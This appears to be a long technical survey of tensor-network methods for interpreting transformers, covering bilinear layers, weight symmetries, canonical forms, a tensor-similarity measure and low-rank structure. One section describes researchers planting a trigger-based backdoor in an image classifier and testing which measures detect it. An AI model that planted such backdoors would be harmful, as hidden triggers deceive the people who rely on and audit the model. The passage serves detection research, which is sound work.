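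$$\sigma(z) = \frac{z - 0.01\,\mathrm{sgn}(z)}{1 + 0.5\,|z|}$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}(z)$ is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of $z$. Inputs of 2 and −2 give about 1 and −1, so the function treats both signs alike, as a bilinear layer does, but its output never goes beyond 2 in either direction. On children's stories, a four-layer model with this function reached a loss of 1.9020, the lowest of the five designs tested, but ReGLU, which uses ReLU in place of swish, reached 1.9021.

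| Test | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer, missing text | 1.648 | 1.645 | 1.636 |
| Pearce and colleagues, equal data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Pearce and colleagues, equal time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| Abohwo and Mosen, children's stories | 1.9065 | 1.9021 | 1.9042 |

Signed Quadratic Shrink also loses the main advantage of a bilinear layer. It divides by an expression that contains $|z|$, so the layer is no longer a polynomial and no single tensor describes it exactly. Abohwo and Mosen analyze the weights as if the activation function weren't there. This gives a weaker guarantee than an exact equation, although on images of digits and clothes, the most important patterns they extract closely resemble those from real bilinear layers.

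Bilinear layers did somewhat worse on photographs of house numbers. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* reports accuracy 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower for its networks than for ReLU networks of the same depth, although it claims the two are equally accurate.

### Riggs's test of whole models

Replacing softmax is a bigger change than replacing swish. In January 2026, Riggs published a comparison of four language models, each with about 500 million parameters and trained on web text. The models paired either SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layers with either softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs counted how many batches each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference, but the full tensor transformer, which uses bilinear layers and bilinear attention, needed about 4 percent more batches than the standard model.

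Riggs's personal estimate of the true difference runs from 15 percent worse to 10 percent better. It is that wide for several reasons:

- Bilinear attention has twice as many query and key matrices, which gave those models about 10 percent more parameters. Riggs tried to control for this with another attention design that also uses extra matrices, but it performed very badly, possibly because of a bug.
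- Softmax attention ran much faster because it used specially optimized code. Riggs compared the models as if each training step took the same time, on the assumption that someone could write equally good code for bilinear attention.
- At the size of the smallest GPT-2, the tensor models did much worse. One might conclude that they improve faster with scale, but Riggs thinks a likelier cause is that other people had tuned the training code for softmax models of exactly that size.

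The results make it unlikely that tensor transformers of this size are hopelessly inefficient. But all four models were the same size, so the results don't show how the gap changes with scale and are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Riggs has left that question to future work. Riggs later called tensor transformers "conservatively" 90 percent as efficient as ordinary ones, which is more optimistic than the lower end of the original range.

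### Long texts and the limit on rank

For long texts, bilinear attention could be cheaper than softmax attention. The product of two dot products is itself a dot product of two longer vectors:

$$(q \cdot k)(q' \cdot k') = (q \otimes q') \cdot (k \otimes k')$$

For example, let $q = (1, 2)$, $k = (3, 1)$, $q' = (1, 0)$ and $k' = (2, 5)$. The two dot products are 5 and 2, so their product is 10. The longer vectors are (1, 0, 2, 0) and (6, 15, 2, 5), and their dot product is also 10.

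If a head's queries and keys have length $d_h$, the longer vectors have length $d_h^2$. Before masking, the table of attention weights for $n$ positions is therefore an $n \times d_h^2$ matrix times a $d_h^2 \times n$ matrix, so its rank is at most $d_h^2$. Softmax attention has no such limit, since taking exponentials can raise the rank as high as $n$. (A causal mask can raise the rank of a bilinear table too. A 3-by-3 table of ones has rank 1, but setting the entries above the diagonal to zero gives it rank 3.)

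The same factoring lets us change the order of multiplication, as in linear attention. Calculating the table of weights first takes on the order of $n^2 d_h$ multiplications. Combining the keys with the values first takes on the order of $n d_h^3$, and with a causal mask the head can do this by keeping a running total. Dividing one count by the other shows that the second order becomes cheaper when

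$$n > d_h^2$$

For $d_h = 128$, the crossover is at 16,384 tokens (Riggs's post mistakenly gives 1,600). At a million tokens, the second order needs about 61 times fewer multiplications, ignoring constant factors. But the limit on rank also starts to matter at the crossover, because the table has more than $d_h^2$ rows only beyond that length. The head needs less computation on long texts because it compresses the text so far into a running total of fixed size. Nobody has yet shown how much this compression hurts a large model on long texts, and Riggs's test did not measure it.

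### Do the findings carry over?

Most language models in use are not tensor transformers, so a mechanism found in a tensor transformer matters more if ordinary models contain it too. Riggs argues that the feed-forward layers, at least, are similar enough for findings to transfer. In both SwiGLU and bilinear layers, a neuron's output can be positive or negative, so it can push the residual stream in either of two opposite directions and store two mutually exclusive things, whereas a ReLU neuron can push in only one direction. On this view, a bilinear model is a better guide to DeepSeek-V3 than GPT-2 is, and findings from older architectures are the ones that may not transfer.

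The best evidence for the similarity comes from Pearce and colleagues, who converted TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, from SwiGLU to bilinear layers. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) had already reported that this was possible. The method multiplies the exponent in swish by $\beta$, which starts at 1. At $\beta = 0$, swish halves its input, so the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the conversion, and the gap was still shrinking. TinyLlama's original training had used 3 trillion tokens, so the conversion took very little extra training.

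This shows that a SwiGLU model is close to a bilinear model that performs almost as well. The two may still work differently, because the weights changed during the conversion and Pearce and colleagues did not compare the mechanisms before and after. Swish can shrink a neuron's output nearly to zero, as in the example where −6 became −0.7. The original model may have relied on this, and the converted model would then have needed another way to do the same thing.

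Attention is a harder case. TinyLlama kept its softmax, so the experiment provides no evidence about bilinear attention. Riggs reports that bilinear attention spreads its weights over more positions than softmax does, and expects larger differences in attention than in the feed-forward layers. Many large models also use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many feed-forward layers. Choosing those layers isn't a tensor operation either, although Riggs thinks most of the benefits would remain.

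Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede that their methods don't apply to most of the best current models, but defend tensor transformers as test beds even without wide adoption. Riggs goes further and doubts that converting the largest models is the main goal. A smaller tensor transformer that people fully understood could be valuable for a single task where failure has serious consequences, such as driving a car, even if the findings didn't carry over to other models. Researchers could test directly whether findings carry over by finding a circuit in a tensor transformer, predicting a matching circuit in a SwiGLU model trained on the same text, and then looking for it.

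### Exact algebra, unsolved model

Later in 2026, Riggs reported being unable to interpret even a tensor transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2. Riggs was also finding a language task and some artificial problems very hard to reverse-engineer. Since tensor transformers should be easier to interpret, Riggs takes this as a sign that researchers are still fundamentally confused about what they are looking for. The difficulty also suggests that softmax and activation functions are only part of the problem, since these models don't have them.

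Part of the difficulty is choosing how to split the tensors. According to Riggs, the standard ways of splitting them are mathematically principled but have not produced parts with a clear meaning. The algorithm in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* reduces the number of parts in each layer, but nearly every part still connects to nearly every part of the next layer. Rotating the parts can reduce the number of these connections, but the method requires all the directions in a layer to be perpendicular, and the features a model has learned may not be perpendicular. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) finds interpretability less developed than any other use of tensors it covers except tokenization.

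Riggs has proposed starting with artificial languages built from known patterns, so that researchers can check their answers. In an early example, a two-layer tensor transformer without feed-forward layers learned a language in which "alice" is followed by "sees" 70 percent of the time, "helps" 20 percent and "finds" 10 percent. These statistics are visible in the direct path from embedding to unembedding. The language also has four rules that depend on an earlier word, such as "at" following "big" if "beach" came before. Two of the rules appear in the weights as positive attention. The other two appear as negative attention combined with a negative OV circuit, which multiply to raise the right word's score, so someone who looked only for positive attention would miss them.

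## Symmetry: different weights, same function

If we reverse the signs of every attention weight in a bilinear attention head and of its OV circuit, the head's output does not change. Two of the four rules in Riggs's artificial language appeared as negative attention with a negative OV circuit. Unless those rules share a head with the positive ones, the difference in sign may not reflect any difference in how the model works. Every transformer allows many changes of this kind, so anyone interpreting its weights has to know which of their properties such a change could alter.

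Here, a symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. Physicists call the freedom to make such changes gauge freedom. Researchers also use "symmetry" for the way a network's outputs respond to changes in its inputs. For example, reordering the queries of an unmasked head reorders its outputs.

### A matrix and its inverse on one line

In a tensor diagram, a bare line is an identity matrix, and the identity is the product of any invertible matrix $M$ and its inverse. We can therefore draw $M$ and $M^{-1}$ on any line that joins two shapes, then contract each with the shape next to it. This changes the numbers in both shapes but not the tensor that the whole network represents. Since $M$ can be any invertible matrix, infinitely many networks with the same layout represent that tensor, as Evenbly (2022) explains in *A Practical Guide to the Numerical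 Implementation of Tensor Networks I*.

An attention head in GPT-2 has two internal lines of size 64. One of them joins $W_Q$ to $W_K$ in the attention score. If we multiply $W_Q$ by $M$ and $W_K$ by the transposed inverse of $M$, the QK circuit stays the same:

$$(M W_Q)^{\top}(M^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^{\top} M^{\top} M^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

(Papers that write tokens as rows put $M$ on the right, as $W_Q M$ and $W_K M^{-\top}$.) To check this with numbers, take

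$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrices are

$$M W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-\top} W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and both pairs give the same QK circuit:

$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 7 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

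The queries and keys do change. Suppose the attending token is (0, 1) and the token it attends to is (1, 0). With the original weights, the query is (2, 1), the key is (3, 1) and the score is 7. With the new weights, the query is (3, 1), the key is (3, −2) and the score is still 7. The second entry of the key changes from 1 to −2, so its sign depends on the choice of $M$ and isn't a property of the head.

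The other line joins $W_V$ to $W_O$. Averaging the values is linear, so a matrix applied to every value passes through the average and cancels against its inverse in $W_O$, leaving the OV circuit unchanged.

Each of the two matrices has $64^2 = 4{,}096$ free entries. Across its 144 heads, GPT-2 therefore has 1,179,648 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output, equal to about 1 percent of its parameter count. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar total for a transformer with 110 million parameters. It also reports that such changes left the outputs of GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters the same to machine precision.

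### What restricts the choice of M

Many recent models encode position with rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead of GPT-2's position vectors. RoPE splits the 64 entries of each query and key into 32 pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. This puts a rotation $R$, which depends on the distance between the tokens, in the middle of the QK circuit:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{i-j} W_K\, x_j$$

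Now $M$ cancels only if it can move past $R$ at every distance. The $M$ from the example can't. When $R$ is a 90-degree rotation, the top left entry of $W_Q^{\top} R W_K$ is −1 with the original weights and 2 with the new ones. The matrices that can move past every rotation act on each pair separately, rotating it and scaling it by a single factor. They have two free numbers per pair, so the QK circuit keeps only 64 of its 4,096 free directions, while the OV circuit keeps all of them. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses these symmetries to find versions of a model that are easier to store at low precision, but it leaves the QK rotations alone because too few remain to be useful.

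Fewer changes are possible when there is an activation function between the two matrices. Suppose the function is ReLU, two neurons hold (3, −2), and $M$ adds the second neuron's value to the first. Applying ReLU and then $M$ gives (3, 0), but applying $M$ and then ReLU gives (1, 0). Reordering the neurons always works, because the same activation function applies to each one. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the additional changes that particular functions allow. With ReLU, we can multiply a neuron's input weights by any positive number if we divide its output weights by the same number. With tanh, we can flip the signs of both the input and output weights.

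GPT-2's GELU allows neither change, so we can only reorder the neurons. Even so, the 3,072 neurons in each layer have more than $10^{9000}$ possible orders. SwiGLU allows slightly more, because one of its two input matrices has no activation function. We can rescale any row of that matrix and compensate in the output matrix.

### Is the list complete?

Finding some of a network's symmetries is much easier than finding all of them, but for a single attention layer the list is essentially complete. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that if two layers with RoPE compute the same function, they differ only in the order of their heads and in the matrices just described. The theorem assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer have the same QK circuit. Almost all weights meet these conditions.

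The proof starts by subtracting one layer from the other, which gives a layer that has twice as many heads and always outputs zero. Tran and colleagues show that heads with different QK circuits can't cancel each other on every input. Each head in one layer must therefore have a partner in the other with the same QK circuit, and the two heads' OV circuits must then be equal too.

They also suggest that the smaller symmetry group helps explain RoPE's popularity, because fewer of the weights are redundant. The gain seems too small to have helped much. In a model the size of GPT-2, it would be about 580,000 parameters, or half a percent of the total.

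It is still an open question which changes to the weights leave a whole transformer's function the same. Wang and Wang describe the symmetries of a full transformer as a product of separate symmetries for each layer. But in models that use RMSNorm, we can also rotate the entire residual stream once we have folded the learned scales into the weights. This rotation changes the weights of every layer at once, so it doesn't belong to any single layer. Tran and colleagues, writing later, knew of no complete account of symmetries across layers. One smaller redundancy is the fixed bias vector that GPT-2 adds to every key. It shifts all the scores of a given query by the same amount, which has no effect because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

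Symmetries explain some of the differences between separately trained models. Tran and colleagues retrained the first attention layer of several small models from different random weights, keeping the other layers fixed. They measured the barrier between two results, which is the extra loss at the worst point on a straight line between the two sets of weights. Putting the heads in matching order left 62 to 91 percent of the barrier. When they also chose the best matrices for each head, 7 to 12 percent remained.

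But when they retrained whole models on large datasets, every pair they tested had a substantial barrier. Large models may really learn different solutions, or there may be a better alignment that nobody has found.

### Measurements that depend on the gauge

A measurement that changes with $M$ cannot be a property of the function. One example is the size of a head's gradients, which engineers often use to judge the head's importance. Gradients measure how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. Multiplying $W_Q$ by $c$ and dividing $W_K$ by $c$ has no effect on the output, but it divides the query gradients by $c$ and multiplies the key gradients by $c$. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that by choosing $c$ for each head, we can put the heads in any order of gradient size.

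In the most extreme of 14 tests, Kim made two versions of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and both made identical predictions. Kim then removed 22 heads from each version using that version's own gradient ranking. The two sets of removed heads differed by four, leaving accuracies of 50.92 and 94.84 percent. Since Kim chose the scales, the test shows that such a gap is possible, but not that it is typical. Balancing the weights in eight public models took factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. But some compression tools do rescale weights in this way, and even the mildest rescaling Kim tried changed the rankings.

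The QK and OV circuits avoid the problem because they don't depend on $M$. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, uses the QK circuit to measure how far RoPE can change a head's scores:

$$\rho = \text{average over } \Delta \text{ of } \frac{\lVert W_Q^{\top}(R_\Delta - I)\,W_K \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^{\top} W_K \rVert_F^2}$$

The average runs over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model can handle. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's scores don't depend on any of these distances. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with a low $\rho$ tended to behave more like induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. This makes sense because an induction head has to find a matching token however far back it is. But $\rho$ only narrows the search for induction heads. In the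 largest model, capturing the ten strongest meant including the 30 percent of heads with the lowest $\rho$. Bento also had to run the models on repeated random tokens to identify those ten.

### Canonical forms

Physicists usually deal with gauge freedom by agreeing on one choice of $M$ for each line, which they call fixing the gauge. The usual choice for a matrix product state, called canonical form, turns every tensor except one into an isometry, a map that preserves the length of vectors. The remaining tensor is called the orthogonality center. Taylor draws isometries as triangles, and a triangle joined to its own mirror image becomes a bare line. When we calculate the norm of the state, the triangles therefore cancel from both ends inwards, leaving only the orthogonality center.

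A network of two matrices shows why this is useful:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values of $B$ are 10 and 1, but dropping the second direction because its singular value is smaller would delete the 100 from the product. If we first move $A$ across the line, the left matrix becomes the identity, which is an isometry, and the right one becomes $AB$. The singular values of $AB$ are those of the whole network, so we can see that the first direction is the one to drop.

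Evenbly shows that this works for every network without loops. Once a tensor is the orthogonality center, the best truncation of that tensor is also best for the whole network. White's DMRG algorithm relies on this. Networks with loops generally have no exact center, although *Gauge fixing, canonical forms and optimal truncations in tensor networks* (2018) proposes a substitute that works on any line.

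*Hand-waving and Interpretive Dance* (2016), a set of lecture notes, points out that canonical form still lets us insert a rotation on each line. A singular value decomposition at the line removes most of this remaining freedom. For an attention head, this means decomposing the QK circuit. In the worked example, applying $M$ changes the singular values of $W_Q$ from 2.41 and 0.41 to 3.30 and 0.30, but those of the QK circuit stay at 8.24 and 0.24.

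The singular value decomposition of a head in GPT-2 gives up to 64 pairs of directions, each with one direction for the attending token and one for the token it attends to. If the singular values are all different, these pairs are unique apart from their signs. So two people who study equivalent versions of a model will find the same pairs, which is not true of single query directions. The pairs may still be hard to interpret, because the decomposition makes the directions perpendicular and the features that a head has learned may not be.

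*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* provides the clearest example of what an interpreter gains from canonical form. Its algorithm puts a three-layer image network into this form before ranking the directions on each line. Each line has 256 directions or slightly more. By one measure, the four lines effectively use between 2.1 and 13.3 of them, whereas decomposing each layer on its own gives between 83 and 229. The canonical form also shows that about 90 percent of the norm of the first two layers comes from terms that multiply a feature by the constant 1, which makes those layers nearly linear. Decomposing the layers separately does not reveal this.

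Other researchers prefer to remove the freedom during training or make use of it. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) breaks the rotational symmetry of attention heads while the model learns. Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models*, describe using random gauge changes to protect privacy. The changes scramble what the individual tensors reveal about the training data without changing the model's function, but they also make the model harder to reverse-engineer.

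### Comparing two networks as polynomials

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose a measure called tensor similarity for checking whether two tensor transformers compute the same function. It compares the polynomials that the networks compute. If we instead compared their weights entry by entry, a harmless change of gauge would look like a real difference, and if we compared their outputs on a dataset, we would miss any behavior that the dataset doesn't trigger.

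The measure applies to the whole tensor, with every internal line contracted, so each $M$ has already canceled against its inverse. One redundancy remains. Take the bilinear neuron with $L = (1, 1)$ and $R = (1, -1)$, which computes $x_1^2 - x_2^2$. Swapping $L$ and $R$ doesn't change the function, but it does change the tensor:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

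If we multiply matching entries and add them up, we get 0, so a direct comparison finds nothing in common between two identical functions. The off-diagonal entries are to blame. In the first tensor, they contribute $-x_1x_2$ and $+x_2x_1$, which always cancel. Averaging each tensor with its transpose, a step called symmetrization, removes them, and both tensors become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

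A symmetric tensor and its polynomial determine each other. For a quadratic in two variables, the diagonal entries are the coefficients of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, and each off-diagonal entry is half the coefficient of $x_1x_2$. The same correspondence holds at any degree $n$, where symmetrization averages over all $n!$ orders of the input legs. Appending a constant 1 to the input accounts for lower-degree terms.

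Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between two symmetrized tensors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A, B) = \frac{\langle A, B \rangle}{\lVert A \rVert\, \lVert B \rVert}$$

Here $\langle A, B \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also define a version in which $\langle A, B \rangle$ equals the average product of the two networks' outputs when the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution. The average follows from the pairing rule that Dyer and Gur-Ari used for random weights. For two symmetric matrices, it is

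$$\mathbb{E}[a(x)\,b(x)] = 2\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij} + \Big(\sum_i A_{ii}\Big)\Big(\sum_j B_{jj}\Big)$$

The tensors for $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ share no nonzero entries, so their plain similarity is 0. Under this Gaussian metric it is 1/3 rather than 0 because neither function is ever negative. The formula contains only weights, so we can compute this similarity without sampling inputs.

### One layer at a time

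For deep networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid writing out the full tensor by working upwards through the two trees together. At each layer, they keep a matrix $G$ that records how strongly each output of one network's layer overlaps with each output of the other's. It starts as the identity, and a bilinear layer updates it as follows:

$$G' = D_A\Big[(L_A G L_B^{\top}) \odot (R_A G R_B^{\top}) + (L_A G R_B^{\top}) \odot (R_A G L_B^{\top})\Big] D_B^{\top}$$

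The second product inside the brackets accounts for symmetrization by pairing each $L$ with the other network's $R$. For the neuron and its swapped copy, the first product is 0 and the second is $2 \cdot 2 = 4$. Comparing either one with itself also gives 4, so their similarity is $4/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 1$, as expected for two neurons that compute the same function. In a deep network, the trace of the last $G$ is the inner product of the two full tensors.

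With more than one layer, however, the guarantee is weaker than Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest. The calculation symmetrizes each layer separately, because averaging over all the input legs at once would destroy the tree. Suppose one network computes $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another starts with $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$. Both compute $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, but every entry of the first $G$ is 0, so their similarity is 0. A low score therefore doesn't prove that two functions differ, although a score of 1 still proves that they match up to scale. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores how a mechanism is spread across layers, and this one doesn't. Someone who studies mechanisms might still welcome the low score, since the two networks group their inputs differently.

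### Forgetting, modular addition and a backdoor

Three of the four main experiments used a single bilinear layer, so this problem didn't arise. In the first, a network learned to read the digits 0 to 4 in photographs of house numbers, then learned the other digits one at a time. Next, the researchers took the nines out of the training data and later put them back. The part of the tensor that produces the score for 9 was similar across all the stages without nines, and nearly perpendicular to the same part in the stages with them. Comparing the outputs or the raw weights showed this much less clearly.

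The second network learned to add numbers modulo 113. It quickly memorized its training examples, and its accuracy on new ones later jumped to 100 percent. Tensor similarity showed that the network was still reorganizing after the jump. The Fourier frequencies it used settled only near the end of training. Researchers already knew this mechanism, so the experiment tested tensor similarity.

In the third experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor by stamping a small black diamond on 10 percent of the training photographs and labeling all of those as 9. The network then classified 96 percent of stamped photographs as 9 but still classified 81 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly, so a normal accuracy test would not have exposed the attack. To see which measures could detect it, the researchers compared snapshots from before and after. The contrast in the table is the average similarity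 within each of the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

| What they compared | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean photographs | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped photographs | 0.62 |

The outputs on stamped photographs give the strongest signal, but only someone who already knows about the diamond could run that test. Tensor similarity does best among the methods that don't require this knowledge, and it points to the affected digit. But it needs snapshots from before the attack, which someone who downloads a finished model won't have. It also doesn't distinguish a backdoor from ordinary learning, since adding real nines to the training data also changed the score for 9. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for detecting changes is more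 thorough than their evidence for tracing them to particular components.

### From Gaussian inputs to language

The fourth experiment used the two-layer, attention-only language model in which tensor similarity showed abrupt changes during training. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The other measures, including one that compared the model's outputs on random Gaussian inputs, separated only the earliest snapshots from the rest. For a single layer and inputs of the same scale, that comparison should agree with the Gaussian version of tensor similarity. Their disagreement suggests that some of the abrupt changes may come from how the calculation handles layers, or from differences in scale, rather than from changes in the function itself.

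Real text is also nothing like a Gaussian distribution. This model's embedding can produce only 4,096 different vectors, and most random vectors are not close to any of them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used small networks that had to find the second largest of four numbers to test how much the input distribution matters. For eight of nine distributions, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the actual outputs. But on six of the nine, the networks were right about half the time or less, partly because a purely quadratic layer can't distinguish $x$ from $-x$.

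The correlation fell to 0.61 when the last number was always −10. That number is almost never the second largest, so the networks learned never to choose it, and many of their weights stopped affecting the answer. Tensor similarity still counted those weights. For the same reason, it can detect a backdoor that clean data never triggers, but in a language model it could also report large changes that wouldn't affect the model's output on any text.

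## Low rank: when a large tensor has few working parts

Many weights in a trained network have little effect, as in the small networks that learned never to choose the last of their four numbers. Low rank is the simplest case. A matrix with hundreds of rows and columns may have only a few independent directions, which might be the parts of a mechanism. But designers often impose a low rank before training, so we first have to know where it came from.

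### Rank before and after training

The rank of a GPT-2 head's QK circuit can't exceed the head size of 64, whatever the head has learned, so any effect of training has to show up in the relative sizes of the 64 singular values. One way to summarize them is a formula that Pearce and colleagues apply to eigenvalues, which roughly counts the values that matter:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_a |s_a|\right)^2}{\sum_a s_a^2}$$

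If all 64 singular values are equal, the result is 64. If one is 10 and the other 63 are 0.1, it is about 2.6. The fair baseline is a random head of the same shape, because its singular values are also unequal.

The August 2026 survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* includes an experiment on imposed structure. The researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens, with its weight matrices forced into one of four compact forms:

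- The low-rank form is a product of two thin matrices.
- The tensor train is a chain like a matrix product state, with the input legs at one end and the output legs at the other.
- The tensor train matrix is also a chain, but every tensor in it has one input leg and one output leg.
- The Kronecker form is a sum of Kronecker products. The Kronecker product of $A$ and $B$ replaces each entry of $A$ with that entry times the whole of $B$.

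The Kronecker product of the 2-by-2 matrices $A$ and $B$ from the first worked example has 16 entries and rank 4, although only 8 numbers determine it. A matrix can therefore have few working parts without having low rank. If we instead group both legs of $A$ on one side and both legs of $B$ on the other, the same 16 numbers form a matrix of rank 1.

| Form of the weights | Parameters outside the embeddings | Rank of the matrices examined | Final loss |
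|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85 million | not reported | 3.345 |
| Kronecker | about 34 million | full | 3.559 |
| Low-rank | about 34 million | limited | 3.621 |
| Tensor train matrix | about 34 million | full | 3.769 |
| Tensor train | about 34 million | limited | 3.874 |

In the low-rank and tensor train models, the singular values dropped sharply at exactly the limit the researchers set. Someone who saw only the singular values might mistake this drop for a discovery about language. Rank also does not explain which form works best, since the low-rank model beat one of the two full-rank forms.

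### A regrouping in DeepSeek-V3

Imposed low rank can be very useful to engineers. A model that writes one token at a time stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads of size 128 in each layer, so ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek (2024) avoids this with multi-head latent attention, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. One matrix, $D$, compresses the residual stream at each position into a short vector $c$, and two others expand $c$ into the keys and values of all the heads:

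$$c_j = D x_j, \qquad k_j = U_K c_j, \qquad v_j = U_V c_j$$

The model stores only $c_j$, which has 512 entries, and a small extra key with 64.

It might seem that the model has to rebuild every key before it can calculate a score. A diagram shows why it doesn't. For one head, the query, $U_K$, $D$ and $x_j$ form a row of shapes joined by single lines, and we can contract a row in any order:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^{\top}(U_K c_j) = (U_K^{\top} q_i)^{\top} c_j$$

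For example, take

$$q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rebuilding the key gives (3, 3, 3) and a score of 9. Moving $U_K$ to the query gives (5, −1), whose dot product with $c$ is also 9. In DeepSeek-V3, rebuilding the keys of all the heads would take about 8.4 million multiplications per layer for every earlier token, while transforming the queries takes that many only once, however long the text is. $U_V$ can merge with the output matrix in the same way.

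Rotary position encoding interferes with this regrouping because its rotation comes between the query and $U_K$, so the transformed query would be different for every earlier token. *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) writes out the regrouping and notes that it works only for the part of the key without rotation. DeepSeek therefore applies the rotation only to the extra key, which all the heads share, and adds the scores from the two parts.

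According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the model stores 70 KB per token. LLaMA-3.1 405B stores 516 KB and Qwen-2.5 72B stores 327 KB, although both already save memory by sharing keys and values among groups of heads.

The drawing makes it easy to see which shapes can merge and where the rotation blocks them. The memory saving comes from the small matrix $D$, and the regrouping is ordinary associativity, but neither explains what any head does. The compression doesn't lower the maximum rank within a single head, because the head's keys have only 128 entries. The limit of 512 matters only when we group all the heads together. Apart from the small rotated key, every head in the layer must take its keys and values from the same 512 directions of the residual stream, and only training determines which directions those are.

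### Eigenvectors of a bilinear layer

In a bilinear layer, nothing in the architecture forces the matrix behind a given output to have only a few large eigenvalues, so finding one that does tells us something about training. Pearce and colleagues analyze the layer's three-legged tensor $T$ in three steps:

1. Choose an output direction $u$, such as the one that raises the score of the digit 5, and attach it to the output leg of $T$. Two input legs remain, so the result is a matrix.
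2. Symmetrize this matrix by averaging it with its transpose, and call the result $Q$.
3. Find the eigenvectors $v_a$ of $Q$ and their eigenvalues $\lambda_a$. Because $Q$ is symmetric, the eigenvalues are real and we can choose perpendicular eigenvectors.

The layer's output in the direction $u$ is then exactly

$$u \cdot B(x) = x^{\top} Q\, x = \sum_a \lambda_a (v_a \cdot x)^2$$

Each term compares the input with a single pattern, squares the result, and adds or subtracts it, so we can study the patterns one at a time. Keeping the $k$ terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best rank-$k$ approximation to $Q$.

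The product $x_1x_2$ is the simplest interesting case. Its matrix is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, and the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Writing out the sum gives a familiar identity:

$$x_1 x_2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2}{4}$$

For the input (3, 2), this is (25 − 1)/4 = 6. The layer multiplies two inputs, but its eigenvectors are their sum and difference, so someone who saw only the eigenvectors would still have to work out that together they compute a product.

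### Digits and a hidden image

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on networks with a single bilinear layer that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothes. Each digit has up to 512 eigenvectors, but only a small fraction have sizable eigenvalues. Keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percent.

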